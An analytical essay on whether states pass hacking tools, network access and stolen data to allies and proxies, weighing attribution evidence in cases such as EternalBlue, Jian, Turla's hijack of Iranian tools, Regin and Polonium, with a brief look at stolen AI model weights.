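# Do states pass hacking tools and stolen data to allies and proxies, and would they pass on stolen AI models?

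## What counts as sharing, and how can outsiders tell?

A state that hacks into other countries' computers accumulates software for breaking in, access to foreign networks, and copied files. Some governments pass part of this to allied states, to companies that work for them, or to armed groups they support. It is hard to establish how often they do so, because both sides keep the arrangement secret and two groups can end up with the same tool without ever having been in contact. The question now extends to advanced AI models, which governments want and which a thief could copy and pass along like any other computer file.

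Sharing, generally called onward transfer, means that someone who holds a tool, data or a design knowingly lets another party have it. A sale counts because the seller chose to sell. Theft does not count, and neither does a leak that puts the tool on the open internet.

### What can change hands

The most familiar item is the exploit, code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to get into a system. Exploits for flaws the maker does not yet know about, called zero-days, are worth the most because no fix exists. Once inside, intruders usually leave an implant, malicious software that lets them return and control the machine. They run their implants from a command server, which also collects stolen files. A state can give a partner the program itself, or a login to a server from which the program already runs. It can also keep everything on its own machines and let the partner work from there,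 which is called hosted access.

Another form of sharing is the access hand-off, in which one group breaks into a network and lets another group use the entry to spy or to carry out an effects operation, meaning one that disrupts or destroys. The access works against only one victim, and only until that victim's defenders notice.

Training is broader and much harder to see from outside. A partner who has learned a method writes new code, which may carry no trace of the teacher. There may also have been no teacher. Ben Buchanan (2016), in *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations*, described how weaker groups pick up methods by watching stronger ones. For a long time only states could stay hidden deep inside a network for long periods, but criminals who hack for money later began to learn how. Stolen data leaves the least trace, because the recipient never has to run it on anyone's network,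 where defenders might find it.

The weights of an AI model belong on the same list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without its developer's permission. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, often keep the weights on their own machines and sell only hosted access. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models that anyone can download. Distillation copies some of a model's ability without taking its weights, by training a second model on the first one's outputs. A government with a strong model may therefore have stolen it, downloaded it, distilled it or received it from a partner, and an outsider looking at the finished system has much the same difficulty identifying its source as with an exploit.

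### Who the parties are

News reports often name a country when they mean one of several different parties. An agency is part of the state, such as an intelligence service or a military unit, and employs its own hackers. Contractors are companies or freelancers that an agency pays. Criminal gangs hack for money and may do a state favours in return for protection. Hacktivist groups claim a political cause; some are made up of volunteers, and others are cover names for an agency. Militias are armed groups, often abroad, that may have hackers. Any party outside the state's agencies is a proxy when it acts for a state or with its support.

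The phrase "Russian hackers" has been used for military officers, an espionage group and a private business. In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* announced charges over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017. It named six serving officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whom researchers had until then tracked under labels such as Sandworm Team and Voodoo Bear. Turla, an espionage group that the British authorities suspect is based in Russia, is separate from that unit, as is a private Russian broker that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the government. If "the Russians" gave Iran a tool, that might mean that the military decided to share it or that a businessman sold it.

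One person can also fill several of these roles. In a 2018 announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy*, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Park Jin Hyok of belonging to the hacking team that researchers call the Lazarus Group. It says he worked for over a decade for Chosun Expo, a front company with offices in China and North Korea and ties to a military intelligence unit called Lab 110. Park and his colleagues there also wrote software for ordinary paying clients around the world.

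Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, and analysts usually state it with low, moderate or high confidence. A claim of sharing needs two such judgements, one for the giver and one for the receiver, and a mistake in either can make one group with two names look like two groups that cooperate. This could easily happen with the espionage group that the security company Symantec calls Buckeye (also known as APT3, Gothic Panda and UPS Team). The group seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, some months before the United States indicted three alleged members, but its tools stayed in use until at least September 2018. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) suggests that the group may have passed some of its tools to an associated group, or may have kept operating for longer than anyone supposed.

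### How two groups come to hold the same tool

The most obvious way for hacking tools to spread is a leak. In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools that it said came from the Equation Group, researchers' name for a team they believe to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The last large batch came out in April 2017 and included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. On 12 May WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread around the world. Microsoft, in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), traced the exploits to those stolen from the NSA. The company had issued a fix on 14 March, but many computers had not installed it. American prosecutors hold the Lazarus Group responsible for WannaCry, but no court has tested the accusation.

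NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also looked like ransomware and carried EternalBlue, but it destroyed data permanently. *NotPetya (2017)*, Minárik's entry in an online toolkit on international cyber law, gives an estimate of more than $10 billion in losses worldwide. Within about ten weeks of the leak, a North Korean team and a Russian military unit had each built a destructive program around the same American exploit. The leak explains this without any deal between Pyongyang and Moscow. The date matters in such comparisons because the leak can explain EternalBlue in foreign hands after April 2017, but not before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

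An exploit can spread without a leak once someone notices it being used. Buchanan gives the example of a 2013 intrusion at the US Department of Labor, which some analysts attributed to a state. The intruders used a zero-day for Internet Explorer 8 against visitors to a page about illnesses linked to nuclear work, which Energy Department staff often read. After its discovery, the exploit was added to exploit kits, which defenders use to test their own networks but which also let less skilled attackers use known exploits. Buchanan cites a large empirical study that found attackers targeted flaws five times more often after the flaws became public.

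According to Buchanan, some capabilities don't spread easily in this way because they require a telephone company's help, trained agents on the spot, or a physical test site, as the sabotage program Stuxnet probably did. This can help analysts look for signs of sharing. Two groups' use of the same well-known exploit is almost no evidence of contact between them, but it would be much harder to explain a capability that normally requires a test site as imitation.

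A skilled intelligence service can obtain another state's hacking tools before they become public. Symantec found that Buckeye had used a variant of an American implant, DoublePulsar, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The variant differed from the one they later released. Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic, perhaps after observing an American attack. It thought a badly secured American server or a rogue insider was a less likely source.

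Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, then tested the recording theory for the security company Check Point. The Chinese tool's network messages contained fixed values of a kind that normally changes with every connection, as though the developers had copied them from a recording. Buckeye had also found its own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had the American original. Lechtik and Grossman think the NSA had most likely attacked a Chinese machine that the group was monitoring. This is an inference, as they say, but both clues support it, and I know of no simpler explanation that fits both.

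Another Chinese group, APT31, got hold of more American code. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw after the defence company Lockheed Martin caught someone exploiting it. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that the exploit, which the paper calls Jian, was a replica of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit. A match in the flaw alone would have proved little, because two teams can find the same flaw independently. But a table of settings inside Jian also matched one in the leaked American files, and Jian collected many details about its target but used only three, which looks like a leftover from somebody else's toolkit. APT31 had copied both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe.

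Dates inside the samples place APT31's copy of the exploit in October 2014, about two and a half years before the April 2017 leak. *Jian*, Check Point's shorter account, leaves open three ways APT31 could have obtained it. The group may have captured the exploit during an American operation against a Chinese target, during one against a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or by attacking the Equation Group's own machines. None of these involves anyone giving the exploit away. The risk of capture is also one reason owners withhold good tools even from allies.

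Turla took over another group's operation. In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described two implants, Neuron and Nautilus, as tools that Turla used alongside its own. In October 2019 the NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), written with the NSA's support, concluded that the implants were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied files, including lists of current victims, passwords, and the code needed to build the tools. It also used Iranian command servers to send its own software to Iranian victims. The US cyber-defence agency CISA, citing Symantec, identifies the Iranian group as APT34, also called OilRig, in *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019).

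Turla's takeover of Iranian hacking tools would have looked like cooperation from inside a victim's network. In some cases an address that researchers associate with Iran first installed an implant, and Turla's machines later connected to it with the right cryptographic keys, as they would have if the Iranians had handed over access. Yet the NCSC judged that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with" what Turla was doing. One clue was that Turla checked more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor, a search it could have skipped if the Iranians had given it a full list. The NCSC published a good deal of evidence for the takeover but less for the Iranians' ignorance of it, so outsiders have to take part of that judgement on trust. Still, the case is a good reason to suspect that talk of Russian-Iranian cooperation in hacking is overstated.

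The last way two groups can come to hold the same tool is through a common supplier. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The broker advertises itself as a reseller to various customers, including the Russian government. On the day Williams was sentenced in February 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian exploit broker called Operation Zero, which MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* connects with at least eight stolen American tools. Two customers of a broker like this could hold identical exploits without knowing of each other.

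Something similar may explain the spread of Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) documents its use by three groups in 2025. A customer of a commercial surveillance company was using parts of it in February. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same code against Ukrainian iPhone users. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit spread, but suggested there was a market for "second hand" zero-days.

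The kit's origin is also unclear. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the American contractor L3Harris say that its Trenchant division built at least part of the kit. TechCrunch also suggests that the kit reached Russia through an employee's sale, but this is speculation. The evidence so far shows that a Russian spy group and Chinese criminals had identical private code within months of each other, but no one has shown that the two groups dealt with each other.

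### A ladder of evidence

Because the same match can arise in so many ways, the table ranks kinds of evidence for sharing, from weakest to strongest, by how many other explanations each leaves open.

| Rung | What it supports | What else could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous announcements: several groups claim attacks on the same target at about the same time | A common enemy, and perhaps an agreement on timing | Imitation; one operator behind several names; attacks that never took place |
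| Shared address: two groups' activity comes from one server or internet address | Both used the same machine at some point | The same hosting company; a new tenant; a break-in by one group at the other's server |
| Shared private code: two groups use code that nobody has published | The code has a common origin | Capture, theft or a common supplier; one group with two names |
| Access passed between groups: one group opens a network and another enters the same way | The later group could find and operate the earlier group's entry | A hijack; a sale of the access through a middleman |
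| Documents or admissions: contracts, internal messages, a guilty plea | Who gave what to whom, and on what terms | Forgery; a witness with reasons to shade the story |

Simultaneous announcements are easy to make, and hacktivists want publicity, so they are best read as evidence about propaganda until a victim or a security firm confirms an intrusion. A shared address is stronger evidence because somebody has recorded actual traffic, but its value depends on timing. Two groups that use one server in the same week are more likely to be cooperating than two that use it a year apart. Even use in the same week would not have shown sharing in Turla's case, because Turla was using Iranian servers without permission.

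Weaker kinds of evidence can add up to a strong case, but often for one group being responsible rather than for several groups sharing tools. Investigators linked WannaCry to earlier North Korean attacks through email and social media accounts that were connected to each other, and through recurring aliases, code libraries and internet addresses. Each is weak evidence alone, but prosecutors argued that together they show the same people carried out all the attacks. An analyst has to rule out that explanation before saying that two groups cooperate.

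When code is private, its date and its differences from the original are the main evidence of how a group got it. Jian and the Buckeye tools both predate the leak, so they were not copied from it, and small defects in each copy suggested that the code had been captured. Such clues are not always available. Itkin and Cohen also noticed that the software wrapped around Jian appears in several other malware families, all of which researchers attribute to Chinese groups. The groups may share a supplier inside China or lend each other code, and the match alone cannot show which. Copyists also hide their borrowing, as Buckeye did when it wrapped the American implant in extra layers of disguise, apparently so that nobody would recognise it.

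The Turla case suggests that outsiders can judge whether one hacking group gave another its access by whether the second group seemed to know where to look. A group that goes straight to the right machine soon after another group has broken into it probably had help, while one that searches thousands of addresses probably did not. This test is imperfect, because a group that had stolen a complete list of victims would also know where to look.

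Documents and admissions can prove that a transfer took place, which weaker kinds of evidence cannot, but they seldom settle every question about it. Williams's plea establishes the sale of the eight components, the written contracts with the broker and the promise of further payments for support, but not which of the broker's customers received the components. The government whose tools they were had no part in the sale. An indictment is slightly weaker evidence than a plea because its charges, though detailed and official, remain accusations until a court has heard them, and officers of a foreign military rarely appear in an American court.

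The ladder is also poor at detecting recent sharing, because evidence can take years to become public. Symantec published its findings on Buckeye about three years after the first attack it could date. Check Point published its account of Jian more than six years after the tool was made. The NCSC first described Neuron as a Turla tool and took almost two years to call it Iranian. In all three cases, researchers could find code on victims' machines. Passing on training or stolen documents leaves no comparable trace, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no recent hand-off of this kind happened.

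## Why would a state give a partner a hacking tool, and why would it refuse?

Outsiders rarely see states share hacking tools, so it helps to know when a state would have a reason to do so. The most developed answer comes from *Cyber Arms Transfer* by Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich. Smeets (2022) argues that a state can copy its hacking code for a partner at almost no cost but has little reason to, because the partner's use can ruin the code for both of them. Teaching the partner to write its own code avoids this risk.

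*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a state's ability to hack into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. The people include programmers and operators, as well as linguists, lawyers and analysts who know the target country. Exploits and tools, such as implants, are the code itself. Infrastructure includes the servers and web addresses used for a single operation, which attackers usually abandon if the operation fails. It also includes longer-lasting preparations, such as databases of possible targets and a cyber range, a mock network for training and testing. Organisation is how the parts fit together, for instance whether military hackers may operate in peacetime and how closely they work with the intelligence services.

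In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets ranked people as the most important element of a cyber capability and exploits as perhaps the least. He said most military operations get in through flaws that the software's maker already knows about. A partner who receives one exploit therefore gains rather little, because it still needs someone who understands the target's network, a server to work from and a plan for what to do once inside.

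### How a partner's use wears out a tool

The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons* contrasts exploits with fighter jets. A country can sell jets to an ally without making its own much worse. Copying an exploit also leaves the original intact, but an exploit works only until someone notices it and the software's maker fixes the flaw, which shuts out every holder at once. Exploits therefore behave like what economists call rivalrous goods, where one person's use leaves less for others.

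How long an exploit keeps working depends on how its holders use it. Visible damage attracts investigators, and a technically skilled victim is more likely to find the code and report it. Using an exploit on more targets also raises the risk of discovery, so an owner may save a good one for a few valuable targets. Once a partner has a copy, it makes these choices for itself. Smeets also mentions "operational tracking" as a reason to withhold code, which probably means that a partner who knows the tool can recognise it elsewhere and follow its owner's operations.

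Arms makers will usually sell finished weapons readily but are reluctant to teach customers to design new ones, because those customers may stop buying and could become a threat. A cyber power has more reason to teach its partners than to give them its tools. It could, for example, run a course on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of input to see where it breaks. The trainees could then find software flaws themselves, and the teacher's own exploits would keep working because it hadn't shared them.

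Even so, an advanced power would offer this kind of help only to governments it trusts, and many do not qualify. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has linked the commercial hacking market to new offensive programmes in states that could not rely on allied services for tools, expertise or instruction. If states lost almost nothing by teaching others, more of these states should have found a teacher. Smeets's theory explains why a state loses less by sharing training than by sharing code, but it doesn't follow that the loss is small. A trained partner may use its skills against the teacher or the teacher's friends.

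Smeets expects states to share spying tools more readily than destructive ones. When a program wipes computers, the victim notices and looks for how the attacker got in, whereas a spying tool can go unnoticed for years. Allies who spy on the same target also have a reason to coordinate, because two different implants on one machine double the chance that somebody finds one and starts searching. A supplier of spying tools can also often see what its partner collects, so it gets some intelligence in return.

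The effect of sharing on blame is harder to predict. If a partner carries out a clumsy attack with a custom implant, the victim may blame the state that wrote it, even though that state did not choose the operation and may not have known about it. But if several states hold a tool, the victim may hesitate to retaliate against any of them, and the supplier can deny its own operations more easily. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who the other holders are, since a victim can infer little from widely used code but will suspect both states if only two close allies use it.

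### A small model of the choice

These costs fit into one inequality. Let *v* be what a tool is worth to its owner each month, *T₁* the number of months it lasts if the owner keeps it, and *T₂* the number of months it lasts if a partner uses it too. Let *B* be the expected cost of taking the blame for what the partner does, and *R* what the owner gets in return, such as intelligence, money or goodwill. Sharing pays when

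*R* > *v* × (*T₁* − *T₂*) + *B*

Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit is worth 10 units a month and lasts 12 months if its owner keeps it to itself, or 7 months if a partner has it too. The owner loses five months of use by sharing it, worth 50 units, before any blame. It should refuse a partner who offers intelligence worth 30 units, but accept one who offers 80 if the expected harm from blame is below 30. If confusion about who is responsible helps the owner, *B* is negative and sharing is easier to justify. With training, *T₂* equals *T₁*, so the owner loses nothing from a shorter lifespan, although it may still be held responsible for what the trainees do.

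If the exploit in this example has the same chance of being discovered each month, an average life of 12 months means a monthly risk of 1 in 12, or about 8%. For the average to fall to 7 months, the risk must rise to 1 in 7, or about 14%, so the partner adds about 6 percentage points. If a more careful owner shares an exploit that would have lasted 24 months on average, the same partner shortens its life to about 10 months, and the owner loses roughly 140 units instead of 50. A careless partner therefore does the most damage to the services that are best at staying hidden.

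A second, equally careless partner does less harm than the first. It shortens the life of the original exploit from 7 months to about 5, and the owner loses about another 20 units. A state that has already shared a tool therefore has less reason to refuse the next request.

How a state helps matters as much as which partner it helps. The table uses the 12-month exploit throughout. For hosted access, it assumes the owner approves every target and so cuts the partner's added risk to a fifth.

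| What the partner gets | How long the exploit lasts | What the owner loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training only | 12 months | 0 units |
| Hosted access, with the owner approving each target | 10.5 months | 15 units |
| A copy of the exploit, for spying | 7 months | 50 units |
| A copy, which the partner uses in a destructive attack that exposes it after one month | 1 month | 110 units |

The model treats every month as equally valuable, although a state may be saving an exploit for a particular war. It also assumes that the owner cannot replace the exploit. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, and one likely reason is that they can replace what they lose. An owner gives up little by passing on an exploit if it has a large stock or if the software's maker is about to fix the flaw anyway, so a partner may well receive tools that are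 near the end of their life. The loss comes from the tool wearing out, so the calculation would be different for the weights of an AI model, which do not wear out with use.

### What NATO members keep from each other

NATO members already trust each other with a great deal, yet they have given the alliance no hacking tools. Instead, they offer "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies". A NATO commander asks for a result, such as disabling an enemy's air defences for a time, and a willing member produces it with its own people and code. In 2018 the German general Wolfgang Renner, head of the alliance's new cyber operations centre, told a conference that NATO would integrate effects "from the allies who are willing to volunteer" (Breaking Defense, 2018).

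Under NATO's cyber doctrine, *AJP-3.20* (January 2020), offensive operations generally go through this arrangement, and the contributing country keeps command of the forces involved. The arrangement is still in place, and *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (C2COE, 2026), from NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, describes it as a way to use offensive cyber effects without transferring capabilities, forces or command authority. Crowther's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* (2026) likewise says that individual countries hold almost all of the alliance's cyber capabilities.

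Mikkel Storm Jensen, a Danish army major, concludes in *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) that NATO coordinates its members' offensive hacking less than it coordinates nuclear weapons. He counts at least 16 members that had offensive capabilities or were trying to get them, and at least nine that had pledged to make them available. For ordinary weapons, NATO plans around what each member has, and in 2004 Denmark gave up its submarines to concentrate on forces the alliance could send abroad. For nuclear weapons, the allies have had a joint planning group since 1966, and they know roughly what the weapons can do.

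Some of his explanation matches Smeets's. An advanced exploit depends on a flaw the enemy does not know about, and a hint is enough to ruin it, so it is safer when fewer people know. Two allies may also hold exploits for the same flaw and want to use them on different targets, in which case the first to attack spoils the exploit for the other. An enemy that captures the code can also use it against the alliance.

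Jensen adds a drawback of sharing that the small model leaves out. A tailored attack reveals how its owner learned about the target, and intelligence services protect their sources even more carefully than their code. An ally can pass on the news that an enemy ship sails at midnight without saying how it knows, but it can't explain a cyber attack without revealing the method. If one member of an alliance promises to disable a radar by hacking, the members whose pilots will fly past it want to know how likely that is to work. The hacking member has strong reasons not to tell them, so Jensen expects the others will often prefer a conventional strike.

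NATO's conduct fits Smeets's prediction but is only a weak test of his reasoning. Jensen points out that members also seem to classify fairly ordinary tools, some not much different from what criminals use, as strictly national secrets. Those tools would lose little from being shared. Old habits in the intelligence services, which run much of this work, may explain the secrecy as well as any concern that sharing shortens a tool's useful life. Jensen also thinks the secrecy could ease in a serious crisis, and that a small member such as Denmark would find it hard to refuse if Washington asked for details in private. That kind of sharing would not appear in NATO's formal rules.

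The other half of the theory, that allies share training instead, has some support. Since 2012 NATO's cyber centre in Estonia has organised an annual exercise called Locked Shields, but it trains people to defend networks. A companion exercise, Crossed Swords, is more relevant because it trains specialists to break into systems. The National Interest also mentions that the French company Thales built the Dutch cyber command's range in 2016, but this was a company's sale and shows only that allies let such facilities cross borders. American "hunt forward" teams, which had worked in 16 other countries by 2022, look for intruders in a partner's networks with its consent. The Americans can give this defensive help without giving up any of their own exploits.

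### Stuxnet and Regin

Two cases seem to contradict the theory, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. In the first, Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. One version interfered with the centrifuges' valves and another with their speed, and both made the damage look accidental. Writers generally treat Stuxnet as joint American and Israeli work, but Jensen and Smeets both say "allegedly". Smeets traces the public story to journalists such as Kim Zetter, and neither government has formally acknowledged the operation. The code shows that its makers knew the plant in detail, which narrows the list of suspects, but it can't show how two countries divided the work.

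If the usual account is right, the partners shared far more than code. According to Smeets, they rebuilt part of the plant to test the program, using centrifuges that had belonged to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. He also says a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that helped them update and install it. Because the partners were working together against one target, neither put the other's tool at risk through separate operations. In the model's terms, *T₂* was about the same as *T₁*, and the return was large because both governments wanted the same result. Stuxnet is good evidence that close partners will build a destructive weapon together, but not much evidence about whether one would give the other a finished weapon to use as it liked.

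Regin is a better example of a shared tool. It is a spying program whose operators can add functions as needed, and it became public in November 2014. Unnamed people familiar with the investigations told The Intercept (2014) that Regin had been on the systems of Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company, and of the European Union. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had already linked the Belgacom intrusion to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the EU intrusion to the NSA. Ronald Prins, whose company Belgacom hired to clean its network, said he was convinced that Britain and the United States both used Regin. GCHQ declined to comment, and the NSA said it would not comment on speculation.

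Stronger evidence came two months later, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, from the Snowden files. *Comparing the Regin module 50251 and the “Qwerty” keylogger* (2015), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, showed that the keylogger shared source code with one Regin module and needed another to work. Someone with only a copy of the finished Regin program could hardly have built the keylogger, and Kaspersky concluded that the developers of the two were "the same or working together". The keylogger and the module it shared code with had different identification numbers. Kaspersky raised the possibility that separate groups each had their own range of numbers, which would suit a platform with several users.

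*Der Spiegel* went further, according to CIO's *Link between NSA and Regin cyberespionage malware becomes clearer*. It reported that the keylogger probably belonged to WARRIORPRIDE, a framework used by all the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The combination of private code and leaked documents makes sharing within this group very likely. It is still unclear who wrote Regin and who received it from whom, though Smeets describes the Belgacom malware as developed by GCHQ.

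Regin goes against the claim that states have little reason to share tools, but it fits the more detailed version of that argument. Regin was a spying tool, and the partners already exchanged much of what they collected, so the owner also benefited when a partner used it successfully. The partners were also skilled at staying hidden. The Intercept found traces of Regin's components from as early as 2003, so parts of the program may have been in use for more than a decade before the public learned of it. Outsiders don't know when the sharing began, but it evidently did not make the tool useless quickly. A framework also lasts longer than an exploit, because its owners can replace a module that stops working and keep the rest. It's risky to generalise from this case, since few alliances resemble the Five Eyes.

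### Partners the state does not command

A proxy is often less skilled than an allied intelligence service, so it is likely to use up an exploit faster, and it may have little intelligence to offer in return. But it can offer labour, local knowledge and attacks that aren't openly linked to the state.

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) describes three relations between states and hackers. In delegation, a state hires hackers and directs their work closely, as the United States does with contractors. In orchestration, it gives money, training or tools to a group that shares its aims, and leaves the group to choose many of its own operations. In sanctioning, which here means allowing, it tolerates hackers on its territory whom it could stop.

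The difference matters for any claim that a state has armed a group. The state may have given tolerated criminals nothing but freedom from arrest, and they may have bought or stolen all their tools. A contractor may work with the agency's best code, but under supervision and on the agency's machines. Orchestration is the hardest case to assess, because the group gets real help and the state gives up much of its control over how the group uses it.

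Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan examined this control problem in *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016). A sponsor wants a proxy strong enough to be useful, but a proxy depends less on its sponsor as it grows stronger. The proxy also has its own aims and knows more than the sponsor about its daily activities. If it attacks a target the sponsor would have left alone, the victim may still hold the sponsor responsible, and an operation that no government ordered can lead to a crisis.

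A state that would rather train an ally than give it tools may prefer the opposite with a proxy. Exploits expire, so a group that relies on its sponsor for new ones has to stay on good terms with it. Skills last much longer, and the sponsor can't take them back after a quarrel. A government that doubts a proxy's loyalty may therefore prefer to lend it a few short-lived tools, or to keep the tools on its own servers and let the proxy log in. Under Smeets's theory, a state gives up less by training a partner than by sharing tools, which is probably true for a trusted ally. With an armed group that has its own politics, the sponsor has to weigh the shorter life of a shared exploit against the permanent loss of influence that training would bring.

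It is also doubtful that proxies still hide their sponsors. In its 2020 doctrine, NATO expects attackers to use proxies to conceal an operation's origin or implicate innocent parties, but it also notes that governments can use other intelligence besides digital traces to attribute an operation. American prosecutors named Park Jin Hyok and the military unit they believe was behind his work, despite the use of a front company.

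However, using a proxy may protect a sponsor even if the victim's intelligence service knows who was behind the attack. In NATO, the victim and each state that comes to its defence judge for themselves who attacked, and any joint response is a political decision. About thirty governments have to be persuaded, and a proxy gives the reluctant ones a reason to wait. This protects the sponsor less than secrecy would, but it may be enough for attacks that do limited damage.

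Even this protection conflicts with control. Close supervision leaves traces that investigators look for, such as payments, messages and shared servers. A sponsor that wants to be able to deny everything therefore has to supervise less, which gives it less say over where its tools end up.

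## What has Iran given the hacking groups that work with it?

Iran supports armed groups in several countries and has capable hackers, so it is a good place to look for sharing with proxies. Two state bodies run much of Iran's hacking, according to *Beyond Hacktivism*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or the Guards, is a military force directly controlled by the supreme leader, and the Ministry of Intelligence is part of the civilian government under the president. The Guards run the hacking teams APT33 and APT35, and the ministry runs MuddyWater and APT34, the group whose tools and servers Turla took over.

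Freilich (2024), in *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, ranks Iran with North Korea at the top of the second tier of cyber powers, behind the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel. He argues that hacking suits a country that can't match its enemies in open war and already prefers to act through proxies and deny involvement. Iran therefore has a motive to share and capabilities worth sharing, so analysts are likely to read any resemblance between Iranian and, say, Lebanese hackers as a sign of help from Tehran.

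### Polonium

In June 2022 Microsoft described a previously unreported hacking group that it called Polonium. Over the previous three months the group had targeted or broken into more than 20 organisations in Israel, as well as an intergovernmental organisation that works in Lebanon. Many of the victims were manufacturers, IT companies or suppliers to Israel's defence industry. Microsoft had high confidence that Polonium operated from Lebanon, and moderate confidence that it coordinated its work with hackers from Iran's Ministry of Intelligence.

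Microsoft suspected coordination mainly because Polonium was active in, or trying to enter, several networks that MuddyWater had already broken into. Microsoft thought this suggested that Polonium and the ministry had the same goals, and that the ministry's hackers might have broken into some networks and then handed access to Polonium. It called this a hypothesis and said it was still watching both groups to check it.

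The other reasons were shared habits, which are weak evidence. Polonium and an Iranian group called Lyceum used cloud services, including Microsoft's own OneDrive, to control implants and collect stolen files. Polonium and another Iranian group, CopyKittens, hid the origin of their connections with AirVPN, a commercial service. Anyone can open an account with OneDrive or AirVPN. Microsoft acknowledged that many hackers use public VPNs, and gave the AirVPN match some weight only because of the other overlaps. The OneDrive match looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Google's *Tool of First Resort* (2024) reports that a group probably linked to Hamas was also using OneDrive in September 2023, to store the address of its command server.

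The shared victims may also have an explanation that doesn't involve cooperation. Microsoft had not confirmed how Polonium got into most networks. But about 80% of the victims whose machines it saw contacting its cloud service used Fortinet security devices, and Microsoft suspected that Polonium had exploited a known flaw in them. An Israeli security expert told CyberScoop, in *Previously unreported Lebanon-based hacking group targeting Israel, Microsoft says*, that attackers had perhaps exploited this flaw more than any other against Israel. Two groups looking for the same unpatched devices in a small country will sometimes find the same victims. If Polonium could get in this way, it also had less need for others to give it access.

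How likely the overlap is to be a coincidence depends on how many organisations had the flaw. For illustration, if 500 had it, MuddyWater had broken into 50 of them and Polonium picked 20 at random, the probability of at least two shared victims would be about 60%. If 5,000 had it, the probability would fall to about 2%. Microsoft published neither the number of shared victims nor the number of exposed organisations, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly. It did say that the shared victims were unusual, which would make coincidence less likely.

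None of Microsoft's reasons for linking Polonium to Iran involved shared code. Polonium used its own implants, and the one that Microsoft described in most detail did little more than upload and download files and run commands. ESET's *APT group POLONIUM targets Israel with Creepy malware* (October 2022) lists at least seven custom backdoors that the group had used since September 2021. A group that writes so many small programs probably isn't receiving a finished toolkit from a sponsor. Iranians may have trained the group, but the code contains no evidence of that either.

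Many accounts call Polonium a unit of Hezbollah, the Shia movement and militia that Iran backs, but Microsoft did not. It found no link between Polonium and Volatile Cedar, an older Lebanese group that researchers associate with Hezbollah. The Israeli expert who spoke to CyberScoop made the connection to Hezbollah himself. In February 2024 Google described a group called GREATRIFT as likely linked to Hezbollah, and Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malicious software, lists GREATRIFT as another name for Polonium. This supports the identification of Polonium with Hezbollah, but Google did not explain in detail how it had linked GREATRIFT to Hezbollah.

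The public evidence for Iranian involvement has hardly changed since 2022. MITRE's *POLONIUM* (2022), an entry in a widely used reference on hacking groups, was last revised in July 2026 and still relies on Microsoft's original assessment. The use of similar cloud and VPN services is weaker evidence than even a shared address, because thousands of unconnected customers use the same services. The hand-off would be among the strongest evidence if anyone had confirmed it. Shared victims are somewhere between the two, and Microsoft's "moderate confidence" seems about right, or possibly a little too high.

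### Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis

Reports that Iran has "armed" its allies with cyber weapons often do not distinguish between money, training, tools, access and information. The table separates these for the three armed movements that come up most often.

| Kind of help | Hezbollah | Hamas-linked hackers | Houthis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money for hacking | Figures from one anonymous expert | Nothing specific in public | Nothing specific in public |
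| Training | Second-hand reports | Nothing specific in public | Nothing specific in public |
| Tools | An Iranian hacker's alias in one piece of code | Simple, free or purchased tools, with no sign of Iranian supply | Nothing specific in public |
| Access or joint operations | An Israeli accusation of a joint attack on a hospital | Nothing specific in public | Nothing specific in public |
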